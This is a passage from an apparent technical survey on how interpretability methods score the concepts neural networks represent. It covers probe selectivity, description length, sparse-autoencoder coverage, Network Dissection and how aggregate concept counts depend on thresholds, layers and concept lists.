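Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers, as Hewitt and Liang found for part of speech:

| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Neural probe: accuracy | Neural probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

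Probes on the first layer are more accurate but less selective than probes on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so its probes can rely on memorized tags. Probes on the second layer are barely more accurate than probes on a network with random weights, but their selectivity is 10.8 points higher.

I don't think this settles which layer represents parts of speech better, because selectivity has a problem too. A probe can memorize tags only if the layer makes words easy to identify, so control accuracy also depends on the layer, and subtracting it penalizes a layer for representing words clearly. Pimentel and colleagues add that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. *Probing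 via Prompting* (2022) found a related problem with a method that trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This was the lowest selectivity of any probe in the comparison, although a different test had suggested that this probe learned the least of the task by itself.

More recently, Wang and colleagues measured selectivity for 12 linguistic concepts at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. Control scores hardly changed, so for many concepts the selectivity curve was the uncorrected score curve shifted down. The correction therefore made little difference to when a concept appeared to emerge. They compared when each concept's selectivity rose most steeply with when the training loss first became especially sensitive to that concept's directions. Using the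 uncorrected score instead of selectivity changed which came first in only 2 of 24 cases.

The size of the selectivity was harder to interpret. It was negative throughout training for two concepts, the length of a grammatical link and a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, because a word's identity was easier to read from the activations than either concept. But it rose steadily, so the models were getting better at representing both concepts.

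For five graded concepts, selectivity was higher than the real probe's score. These concepts describe how common a word or short sequence is, and Wang and colleagues trained and tested the probes on different words and sequences. A control probe can't predict the random value of a sequence it has never seen, and its R² was below 0. If the real probe had an R² of 0.60 and the control probe −0.10, selectivity would be 0.60 − (−0.10) = 0.70. So selectivity can't be read as the share of a score that is due to the network. In a case like this, the control no longer measures memorization, and the uncorrected score on unseen sequences is more informative.

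Chess positions have no vocabulary, so researchers who use control tasks on them have to decide what a probe might memorize. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) makes this choice for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will work. Copying works more often for states from early in the reasoning. One control gives all states at the same position in the reasoning the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so knowing the position alone can't help a probe beat this control. The real probes beat it in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

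### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs a thousand examples to learn a concept and the other needs a million. Voita and Titov include this effort in the score. Their score is the number of bits Alice must send to tell Bob all the labels, if both have the activations but only Alice has the labels.

In the version that is easier to run, called the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block she uses a fixed-length code. Both of them then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use the probe's predictions to compress the next block, and so on. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

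L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one. Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no labels, in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block costs 100 bits. If the probe then needs 0.5 bits per label for the second block and 0.2 for the third, the total is 100 + 150 + 120 = 370 bits. For a network whose probe learns more slowly and needs 0.9 bits per label in the second block, the total is 490 bits, even if both probes do equally well on the last block.

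The variational code instead counts the probe directly in the message length. Alice sends the probe's weights, then the labels compressed using them. Weights that can be imprecise without hurting the predictions take fewer bits to send, so a simple rule gives a short message.

On ELMo's word representations, below the two context layers, a neural probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the description length, measured with an online code, was 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was never shorter for them. Description length also separated trained layers from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. For part of speech, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained layer and 95.7% with the random one, while the description lengths were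 192,000 and 294,000 bits.

This is a clear improvement on accuracy, and it makes the choice of probe size less important. It still depends on the set-up, since Alice and Bob have to agree on a kind of probe and a way of training it. Voita and Titov say that their two codes agree, which is mostly true, but the codes disagree in one of their results. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was shorter for random weights than for ELMo's second layer (54,300 bits against 56,800), while the online code was longer (65,000 against 55,000).

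Description length and selectivity also rank ELMo's layers differently. For part of speech, the online code took 96,000 bits with the first layer and 115,000 with the second, so the first layer is better by description length. The findings of a study that reports only one correction may therefore depend on which correction it used.

### How powerful should a probe be?

McGrath and colleagues kept their probes linear so that a probe's success would be evidence about AlphaZero rather than about the probe. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead for using the best probe available. A probe's average loss is the uncertainty about the concept that remains given the layer, plus the probe's own error, so the best probe gives the closest estimate of the information in the layer. They therefore reject the distinction between a layer encoding a concept and a probe learning it.

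That follows if the goal is to measure mutual information. But by their own theorem, a perfect probe would give the same answer for the layer as for the input, and they accept that it is more useful to ask how easily a probe can extract a concept. They don't think a probe's number of layers measures ease, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any function if it is wide enough.

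The best argument for linear probes is that if one can detect a concept, the next layer can too, in a single step. Each unit in that layer usually starts by taking a weighted sum of the current activations, as a linear probe does. A few layers together can compute things that no weighted sum can, so the network isn't limited to concepts that a linear probe can detect.

Pálsson and Björnsson constructed an example where the difference matters by training an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. The input was a chess position written as 768 numbers, one for each combination of square, piece type and colour. The layers had 1,024, 64, 32, 64, 1,024 and 768 outputs. After training, the network reproduced positions with 99.73% accuracy, so the 32 numbers in the middle layer must have contained nearly all the information about the board.

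As training went on, they used a linear probe, a small neural probe and a set of decision trees to test the 32-number layer and the reconstruction for two simple concepts, whether White has a queen and whether White's queen is on its starting square. The linear probe's accuracy kept rising or stayed at 100% at the reconstruction, but levelled off and then fell at the 32-number layer. The layer still held the information, since the reconstruction was computed from those 32 numbers alone, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't fully read. The linear probe's results at that layer alone would have wrongly suggested that the network was losing track of the queen. The neural probe's accuracy there tracked the results at the reconstruction much more closely.

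Pálsson and Björnsson call the scenario somewhat contrived, and few networks have to fit a whole board into 32 numbers. The linear score was correct as a measure of usable information, because the concept had become harder to read linearly. But a falling score doesn't prove that information was lost. The argument about later layers also fails, because the second half of the autoencoder could still use what the linear probe missed. When two networks differ in how tightly they compress their inputs, comparing them only with linear probes is biased against the one that compresses more. I would report both kinds of probe, each with the same baselines.

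Linear probes do respond to real differences inside a network. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) used relatives of sparse autoencoders to trace which features in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, raised a probe's score for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness at every layer. It described each resulting graph of influences with 35 numbers, such as how concentrated the influence was in a few features. These numbers alone predicted the probe's accuracy for held-out combinations of concept and layer, with a rank correlation of 0.91 and an R² of 0.84. A predictor given only the layer had a rank correlation of 0.08. The more accurate probes tended to draw on a few strongly active features. However, the graphs start from the probe's own direction, so this doesn't fully separate the probe's contribution from the network's, and the effect was weaker in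 a second model.

### Correlated concepts in the training data

None of these corrections detects when a probe has learned the wrong concept, such as "orange" instead of "basketball". Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the intended concept.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured how serious the problem is and called the unwanted attribute a nuisance. Let T be the target concept and N the nuisance, each 0 or 1. The scores T and T + 0.5 × N both separate the two classes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, because under either score, inputs with the concept score at least 1 and inputs without it score at most 0.5. But only the second score changes when the nuisance changes.

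The experiment used two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four pairs of target and nuisance:

- whether a restaurant review is positive about the service, with its opinion of the food as the nuisance
- whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, with gender as the nuisance
- whether a product review is negative, with words such as "not" as the nuisance
- whether a product review is negative, with first-person wording as the nuisance

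Klein trained 70 standard linear probes for each pair and model, varying the layer and the training method. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training examples. People or a language model then rewrote test texts to change only the nuisance, and two other checks by language models removed rewrites that changed anything else important. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in the probe's score after a rewrite, divided by the average gap in score between texts with and without the target. A value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target.

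For Qwen, 65 of the 70 biography probes were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC, within a margin of 0.01, but their sensitivity to gender ranged from 0.09 to 0.42. Among the nine equivalent probes for restaurant service, sensitivity to the food ranged from 0.54 to 0.83, so rewriting a sentence about the food moved the service score most of the way to the other class. For first-person wording, the range was 0.11 to 0.22. The probes were all fairly insensitive, at 0.12 or less, only when the nuisance was negation. AUROC didn't reliably show which probes were less sensitive, because its rank correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 depending on the setting.

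Most of this shift came from the examples used to train the probe. First-person wording is about equally common in negative and positive reviews of ordinary products, but the probes still picked it up when the training set linked it to sentiment. When Klein trained them on data without that correlation, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero in three settings. For restaurant reviews in Qwen, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, partly because the model's own directions for good service and good food are similar.

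The same thing could easily happen in chess. In an archive of human games, a side with the bishop pair may also tend to have other advantages. Balancing the number of positions with and without the pair doesn't remove this correlation, so the experimenter would also have to balance the other advantages within each group.

If that isn't possible, Klein suggests choosing between probes by their AUROC on conflicting cases, where the concept is present without the nuisance or the nuisance without the concept. This lowered sensitivity by 0.02 to 0.15 in the three settings where it had been a problem, and reduced average AUROC by at most 0.012. Adding probes trained on activations with the nuisance's directions removed lowered sensitivity in all four settings, by 0.04 to 0.34. Both methods need labels for the nuisance, so they only protect against correlations that someone has thought of.

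## Counting detected concepts and averaging their scores

Once researchers have a detection score for every concept on their list, they still have to combine the scores into one figure. Most of them either choose a cutoff and count the concepts that reach it, or take the average. If s_c is the score of concept c, C is the number of concepts and τ is the cutoff, then

count(τ) = number of concepts with s_c ≥ τ

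mean = (1 / C) × Σ s_c.

The two can rank networks in opposite orders. Here are some invented chance-corrected scores for two chess networks:

| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop pair | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Check | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Pin | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Fork | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Open file | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| **Mean** | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| **Count at 0.5** | 4 | 5 |
| **Count at 0.6** | 4 | 2 |
| **Count at 0.7** | 0 | 2 |

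Q has the higher mean, but P has the higher count at a cutoff of 0.6, because four of its concepts just pass and three of Q's just fail. Moving the cutoff in either direction gives Q the higher count. A 0.6 cutoff treats a score of 0.61 the same as a score of 1, but treats 0.59 as not detected. A mean avoids this problem, but it hides how the scores are spread. A mean of 0.5 could come from a network where every concept scores 0.5, or from one where half the concepts score 1 and the rest score 0.

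For scores between 0 and 1, there is a simple link between the two:

∫₀¹ count(τ) dτ = Σ s_c = C × mean.

The mean score is therefore the average count over all possible cutoffs, divided by the number of concepts. A plot of the count against the cutoff is more informative than the mean or the count at a single cutoff, because it shows the spread of the scores and the area under the curve gives the mean.

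### Counting units that match a concept

The best-known count comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. It builds on the overlap between the outlines that annotators drew and the area where a unit, meaning one grid of activations, responds most strongly. For the labels, Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a collection of about 63,000 images annotated with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For most kinds of concept, the annotations mark the exact pixels. The procedure for a layer has six steps:

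1. Run all the images through the network and collect the activation maps of each unit k.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the area M_k where the unit is above its threshold.
4. For each concept c, compare M_k with the labelled area L_c by computing intersection over union, IoU = Σ|M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ|M_k ∪ L_c|. The sums run over all images that have labels of the same category, such as objects or textures.
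5. Call the unit a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04 for any concept, and label it with the concept that has the highest IoU.
6. Count the different labels in the layer. Bau and colleagues call this the number of unique detectors.

Suppose the images have 1,000,000 positions, so a unit's marked area covers 5,000. If lamps cover 8,000 positions and 1,200 of these are in the marked area, the IoU is 1,200 / (5,000 + 8,000 − 1,200) = 0.10. This is well above the cutoff of 0.04, so the unit counts as a lamp detector, although it misses 85% of the lamp area and 76% of the area it marks is not lamp. A unit at the cutoff matches its concept even less well, with an F1 of only 0.08, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

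The labels are still far from arbitrary. Bau and colleagues took units of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that people had already found interpretable. They showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated each unit and asked whether a label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer (the last one that produces maps), raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. But these patches show each unit only at its most active, when it is most likely to look as if it detects a single concept.

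The 0.5% threshold also limits which concepts can be counted. Broden gives every pixel a colour label. If a colour covers 20% of all pixels, its IoU with a marked area of 0.5% can be at most about 0.005 / 0.20 = 0.025. So no unit could count as a detector of that colour, even if its activation tracked the colour perfectly.

### Rotating the axes

A count of units that detect concepts depends on the axes of the activation space. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. At each position, they multiplied the 256 activations by a random rotation matrix, so that every new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it by less.

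Rotation destroys no information, so the rest of the network could undo it and give exactly the same outputs. A linear probe with weights w gives the same result on the original activations z as a probe with weights Qw gives on the rotated activations Qz. Linear probing would therefore score the two layers as equally rich, unless its training penalty favours particular axes, as a penalty on absolute weights does. The experiment shows that trained networks align concepts with single units far more often than chance would. It also shows that a count of unit detectors depends on both this alignment and what the layer represents.

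### Concepts spread over several units

Fong and Vedaldi's *Net2Vec* (2018) objected that single units are usually the wrong place to look for concepts. A layer has far fewer units, which they call filters, than a complex scene has concepts, so the network must represent at least some concepts with combinations of filters.

They tested this on AlexNet using 682 Broden concepts with pixel labels. For each concept, they used training images to choose the best single filter and to train a weighted sum of all the filters' thresholded maps. They compared the two on separate validation images. In the first layer, the combination did at least as well as the best filter for 91.6% of concepts. This share fell steadily to 75.7% in the fifth layer. When the task was to detect whether an image contained the concept, the share was between 85% and 90% in every layer. For some colours, combinations scored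 up to four times as high as the best filter.

In the fifth layer, outlining worked best with about 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. A lack of data seems to explain most of the cases where a single filter did best. Of the 133 such concepts on the yes/no task in the fifth layer, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, which is very few for fitting a weight to every filter. The percentages therefore probably understate how often concepts are spread across several filters.

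Filters also serve several concepts at once. One filter in the fifth layer appears to respond to animal torsos and helps to identify sheep, cows and horses. Network Dissection gives each unit a single label, so it would count at most one concept for this filter.

This last problem is easy to fix by checking, for each concept, whether any unit reaches the cutoff. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, counted this way for AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite images of each 10-metre square of land in 64 numbers. They scored 159 classes from published maps, such as tree cover and cropland, and counted a class as covered if at least one of the 64 numbers had an AUROC of at least 0.60 for it (or at most 0.40, for a number that falls when the class is present). This gave 151 covered classes, whereas allowing only one label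 per number would have limited the count to 64.

In the same data, the choice of cutoff changes which set of axes covers more classes. Benson and colleagues also scored the 64 principal components, which are the original axes rotated to follow the main directions of variation. At a cutoff of 0.60, the components covered 153 classes and the original axes 151. At 0.65, the components covered 143 and the original axes 147. Bau and colleagues had reported that changing the IoU cutoff left the order of their networks the same. The gaps here are small, but that result evidently can't be relied on elsewhere.

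### Counting learned directions

Network Dissection can label any set of directions, so recent studies often learn better directions first and then count the concepts detected. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn two directions per concept without using labels. The decoding direction measures how strongly the concept is present at a position in an image, and the encoding direction is the direction in which activations move when the concept becomes stronger. Network Dissection then names the decoding directions.

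They applied this to the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, a scene classifier with 512 units in that layer:

| Axes used | Detectors | Distinct concepts | Mean F1 per detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 407 | 269 | 0.29 |
| The layer's own units | 414 | 204 | 0.30 |
| Principal components | 180 | 63 | 0.17 |

The 269 concepts include 165 scenes and 66 objects, but only one colour. All three rows describe the same activations of the same network. Its concept count can be 63, 204 or 269 depending only on the axes, so a comparison of two networks has to choose the axes the same way in both.

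The learned directions found 32% more concepts than the units, with slightly fewer detectors, because fewer of those detectors duplicated one another. Yet their average F1 was marginally lower. Unlike a count of distinct concepts, an average over detectors does not increase with variety. Ten detectors of "airplane" would have the same average F1 as ten equally good detectors of different concepts.

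Doumanoglou and colleagues also report a count that needs no cutoff. They choose each detector's label on one part of the data, measure its IoU on another part, count the distinct labels above a cutoff, and integrate this count over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. By the identity above, the result is the sum of the best detector's IoU for each distinct label. This sum was 37.0 for the learned directions and 18.7 for the units. Dividing by Broden's 1,197 concepts gives average IoUs of 0.031 and 0.016, counting each concept that no detector matched as zero. The score reflects both variety and quality without an arbitrary cutoff, so it seems a better default than the plain count.

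### Coverage and board reconstruction

For sparse autoencoders, the usual aggregate is the average of each concept's best match score. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied small language models trained to continue transcripts of chess or Othello games. The chess model receives only text such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", but linear probes can recover the board position from its activations.

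The researchers trained SAEs on the activations after the sixth of eight layers. They then scored them against a set G of board properties. One such set has 768 properties, one for each combination of piece type, colour and square, such as "white knight on f3". A feature counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction t of the largest value it takes in the data, with t between 0 and 0.9. The coverage of the SAE is

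coverage = (1 / |G|) × Σ_g max_t max_f F1(feature f at cutoff t, property g).

Coverage is the F1 score of each property's best-matching feature, averaged over the properties. It is 1 only if every property has its own feature that detects it perfectly.

Board reconstruction instead allows several features to count toward the same property. For each property, the researchers use 1,000 training games to list the features that, when on, coincide with the property at least 95% of the time. On 1,000 other games, they predict that the property is present whenever any feature on its list is on. They compute the F1 score of the predicted board for each position and average over positions.

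The difference matters when an SAE splits a concept. Suppose four features each respond to a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and never to anything else. Each has perfect precision and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40, and that is the property's contribution to coverage. Together the four features identify the knight every time, so reconstruction gets it completely right. The chess SAEs did contain many features for combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Their best scores for the location of pieces were:

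| Chess model, layer 6 | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An appendix gives lower figures for the SAE on the trained model, 0.41 and 0.67. Reconstruction can also be lower than coverage. For "the player to move can give check", coverage was 0.54 but reconstruction was only 0.27, because few features reached 95% precision.

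Both measures depend on the SAE as well as the network. The linear probes can easily read almost all the information about the board from the layer, so most of the gap between 0.48 and 1 comes from the SAE. SAEs with 8,192 features also had higher coverage than SAEs with 4,096 on the same chess model. If one network has a coverage of 0.5 and another 0.4, the second may represent just as many concepts but have a worse SAE. Karvonen and colleagues designed coverage to compare SAEs on a fixed network, and it works well for that. Comparing networks with it requires SAEs of the same size and design, and preferably linear probes as well.

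Coverage also inherits F1's high baseline for common concepts. For the "can give check" property, it rose only from 0.52 on the model with random weights to 0.54 on the trained one, while the F1 of linear probes rose from 0.19 to 0.93. A feature that is always on would already reach 0.52 for a property present in 35% of positions, so the SAE on the random model may have found nothing better. An average over properties like this one would be mostly baseline.

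### How newer benchmarks combine scores

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) report eight measures of SAE quality separately because they consider no single one adequate. One of these, k-sparse probing, is an average over concepts. For each concept, they select the k features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then train a linear probe on only those features. With k = 1, this measure is similar to coverage. As k grows, it approaches ordinary probing and depends less on whether the SAE gives each concept its own feature.

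In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked how stable these averages are by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The original version of k-sparse probing averages over 5 data sets, and a later version over 113. With k = 1, two single runs had to differ in accuracy by at least 0.035 in the original version, and 0.004 in the later one, for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. Much of this drop comes from averaging over more concepts, though the later version also tunes its probes more carefully.

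Low noise when scoring one SAE didn't guarantee a stable ranking of several. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each and scored them at ten points in training. A different variant came first in each of the three runs, both with k = 1 and 5 data sets and with k = 16 and 113 data sets. With 5 data sets, the rankings for k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4. Very different SAEs were easier to tell apart. Comparing the average scores of two similar systems therefore requires repeated training runs as well as a large test set.

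*MAxBench* (2026) averages each method's scores over all concepts and over ten ways of splitting the data. To select SAE features, it turns each feature into a yes/no classifier at nine different thresholds and keeps the highest Matthews correlation coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables. This selection, like coverage, takes the maximum over features and thresholds.

### The bias from picking the best feature

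The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose a concept's labels are pure noise, with 100 positive and 100 negative examples. A single feature then has an expected AUROC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of

√((100 + 100 + 1) / (12 × 100 × 100)) = 0.041.

On random labels, the best of 64 independent features has an expected AUROC of about 0.60, the best of 1,024 about 0.63, and the best of 16,384 about 0.66. With a cutoff of 0.60, a large SAE could therefore "detect" nearly every random label.

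The remedy is to select the feature on one set of data and score it on another. In this example, that brings the expected AUROC back to 0.5 for any number of features. Fong and Vedaldi split their data this way, as do Doumanoglou and colleagues. The original Network Dissection chose each label and computed its overlap on the same images, and the coverage formula takes its maximum over features and cutoffs without a split.

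Scoring on held-out data doesn't remove every advantage of having more features. Each random mixture of informative activations carries some information about many concepts, and with enough mixtures, one will match a given concept fairly well on new data too. Benson and colleagues scored an untrained SAE with 1,024 random features. It covered 120 of the 159 classes at the 0.60 cutoff, while one of their trained SAEs covered 111.

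In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE from that of the trained one. They do so because SAEs with random weights scored higher the more features they had. They worked with image networks and labelled concepts such as the patterns on a bird's belly. Their score is again the average F1 of each concept's best match, which is either one feature or a group of up to three, any of which can signal the concept.

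After this correction, SAEs with more features no longer automatically scored higher. On the bird photographs, two of the four SAE designs scored highest at 512 and 256 features, among sizes from 128 to 4,096. Groups of features consistently scored higher than single features, as Fong and Vedaldi found for filters, but every SAE still scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations.

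Even the corrected score can mislead. Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a solid or spotted breast, and tested whether the matched features changed accordingly. For a third SAE design, the corrected score kept rising up to 2,048 features, while the response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. The larger SAEs apparently found features that correlated with an attribute in the photographs but didn't represent it.

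Comparing networks by SAE coverage requires both kinds of baseline used in these studies. An untrained SAE on a trained network shows how much of the score comes from having many features to choose from, and a trained SAE on a network with random weights, as in the chess experiment, shows how much comes from the input.

The same bias affects measures that compare two networks directly. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, represent each unit by a list of numbers that summarises the image patches that activate it most. They compare networks either by counting the units that match a concept label, or by finding, for each unit in network M, the most similar unit in network N and averaging these similarities. The average is meant to measure how much of what M represents is also in N. Adding units to N can raise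 this average but never lower it, and swapping the two networks can change the result.

Extra units can represent extra concepts. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768 and retrained it, the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not increase the number significantly. If the count had been mainly due to chance matches, it should have kept growing.

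### Which layer to score

Each layer of a network gives its own set of scores. Researchers can score one fixed layer, average over layers or take the best layer. The choice matters because different concepts appear at different depths. In AlexNet, most detectors in the first two layers were for colours and textures, while detectors for objects and parts were more common in the fifth.

Two hypothetical networks, R and S, each have three layers and represent two concepts, colour and objects. R represents colour early and objects late, while S represents both moderately well in all three layers.

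| | Network R | Network S |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, layers 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.90 / 0.50 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Object, layers 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.20 / 0.50 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.70 / 0.70 |
| **Mean score at layer 3** | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| **Mean over all layers** | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| **Best single layer for both concepts** | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| **Best layer for each concept** | 0.90 | 0.70 |

R is richer if each concept is scored at its own best layer, and S is richer by every other rule. Scoring each concept at its best layer makes sense when the aim is to find out whether a network represents the concept anywhere. It gives full credit to a network that computes a concept early, uses it and then discards it.

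Most of these studies use one fixed layer per network. Bau and colleagues compared networks at the last convolutional layer, where they found the most object and part detectors. Karvonen and colleagues chose the sixth layer of their game models because linear probes were accurate there, and SAEBench's main experiments use one middle layer per language model. Using a fixed layer saves compute, especially when each layer needs its own SAE, and it works well for comparing SAEs on one network. It is risky for comparing networks of different depths, because layer 12 can be near the end of one network and in the first half of another, and even the same relative depth may correspond to different stages of processing.

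Averaging scores over layers, as AxBench does with four layers, avoids relying on one arbitrarily chosen layer. But the average depends on how the network's computation is split into layers. Adding ten layers that copy the last layer's activations would change the network's mean score over all layers, even though the network would still represent the same concepts.

The best layer for each concept would have the same true score after such an addition. But the measured score is a maximum over layers, so a deeper network has more chances to score well by luck. As with features, the layer should be chosen on validation data and scored on test data.

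## The choice of concept list

The invented networks P and Q also show that an aggregate score depends on its concept list. Q had the higher mean over the five concepts, but P scored higher on "pin" (0.65 against 0.55), so a list containing only "pin" would rank P above Q.

Now suppose a researcher replaces "pin" with twenty near-synonyms, such as "a piece is pinned" and "a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one". The networks haven't changed, and each should score about the same on every version as it did on "pin". The means still move:

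| Versions of "pin" on the list | Mean of P | Mean of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.611 | 0.607 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

If a list has k versions of a concept with score a, and n other concepts whose scores add up to S, then

mean = (k × a + S) / (k + n).

As k grows, the mean approaches a, and the other concepts have less and less effect on it. Counting has the same problem. At a cutoff of 0.6, P's count rises from 4 to 23 while Q's stays at 2. An unweighted mean therefore weights each idea by its number of entries, and whoever writes the list chooses that number.

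### Synonyms and level of detail in real lists

Real lists contain near-synonyms too. Many of the chess concepts that McGrath and colleagues took from Stockfish have separate values for White, Black and the difference between them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which uses the same source, also separates the middlegame, the endgame and a blend of the two. One idea, such as threats, can therefore have nine entries on that paper's list, compared with one for a concept that has a single definition.

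The level of detail in a concept list affects the result even when the list has no synonyms. Pont and Garth used an algorithm to find sets of 2, 5, 10 or 20 concepts in a teacher network, trained a student network to match one set, and compared it with a student trained by a rival method. When the concepts described whole images, their student did better than the rival on the set it was trained to match, but not on sets of other sizes. Its average R² over all combinations of training and test sets was 0.35 percentage points below the rival's. When the concepts described small crops of the images, from a 4 × 4 grid, its average was 1.88 points above the rival's. Which student carries more of the teacher's concepts therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides up what the teacher represents.

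### Measuring overlap by interference

Two concepts overlap in a network to the extent that removing the information about one also removes the information about the other. Synonyms are the extreme case. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, object that researchers usually evaluate features one at a time, assuming that concepts are independent.

Pont and Garth measure overlap with erasure, which alters the activations so that a linear probe can no longer predict a given concept. They erase concept i, train a new probe for concept j and record the relative fall in j's score. This is the interference of i with j:

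r(i→j) = 1 − (score of j after erasing i) / (score of j before).

A value of 0 means that erasing i did not affect j, and 1 means that it made j unreadable.

The idea comes from *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026), which used the error rate after erasure rather than the relative fall in accuracy above guessing. The experiment used BERT's activations for short biographies, labelled with 28 professions and two genders. Erasing profession raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, while erasing gender raised the error rate for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%. Always guessing the most common answer has an error rate of 46.5% for gender and 70.0% for profession. Erasing profession therefore removed 31% of the accuracy above guessing for gender, and erasing gender removed 3% of it for profession.

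This is partly because gender takes up a single direction here, while 28 professions take up many. But the number of directions can't be the whole explanation, because removing random directions left the error rate for gender at 0.9%.

Interference near zero means little unless the erasure worked. When Naowarat and colleagues removed only the directions that a standard probe for profession uses, the error rate for gender stayed at 0.8%. But a new probe still predicted profession with 63.8% accuracy, compared with 74.7% before, so most of the information about profession remained.

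Interference depends on the data as well as the network. Suppose two concepts have a correlation of 0.8 in the test data and a network stores each perfectly in its own unit. Linearly erasing the first removes everything that correlates with it, including part of the second unit. The R² of the second concept falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, an interference of 0.64, even though the network stores the concepts separately.

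### Discounting overlapping concepts

Pont and Garth turn interference into an amount that two concepts share. They average the two directions to get ρ and multiply by the smaller of the two scores:

shared amount = min(mᵢ, mⱼ) × ρ.

Subtracting the shared amount from concept i leaves the part that is independent of j. This suggests discounting a list for overlap by counting the first concept in full and subtracting from each later concept the largest amount it shares with any concept already counted.

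Suppose a network scores 0.80 on "can give check", 0.70 on "can give check with the queen" and 0.50 on "open file". Erasing the first concept lowers the score on the second by 90%, and erasing the second lowers the score on the first by 70%, so ρ is 0.8. Neither overlaps with "open file". The shared amount is 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the second concept adds only 0.14. The discounted total is 0.80 + 0.14 + 0.50 = 1.44, compared with 2.00 without the discount.

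The same rule deals with the twenty pins. If the versions overlap completely and nothing else overlaps, together they count for 0.65 in P and 0.55 in Q. The totals return to their original values of 2.70 for P and 3.55 for Q, so Q again has the higher total.

The rule compares concepts only in pairs, so it can give credit to a concept that adds nothing to the list. For example, Stockfish's difference between White's and Black's threats can be calculated exactly from the two separate values. If those values are independent and have equal variance, erasing either one only halves the R² of the difference, so the rule would give the difference half credit.

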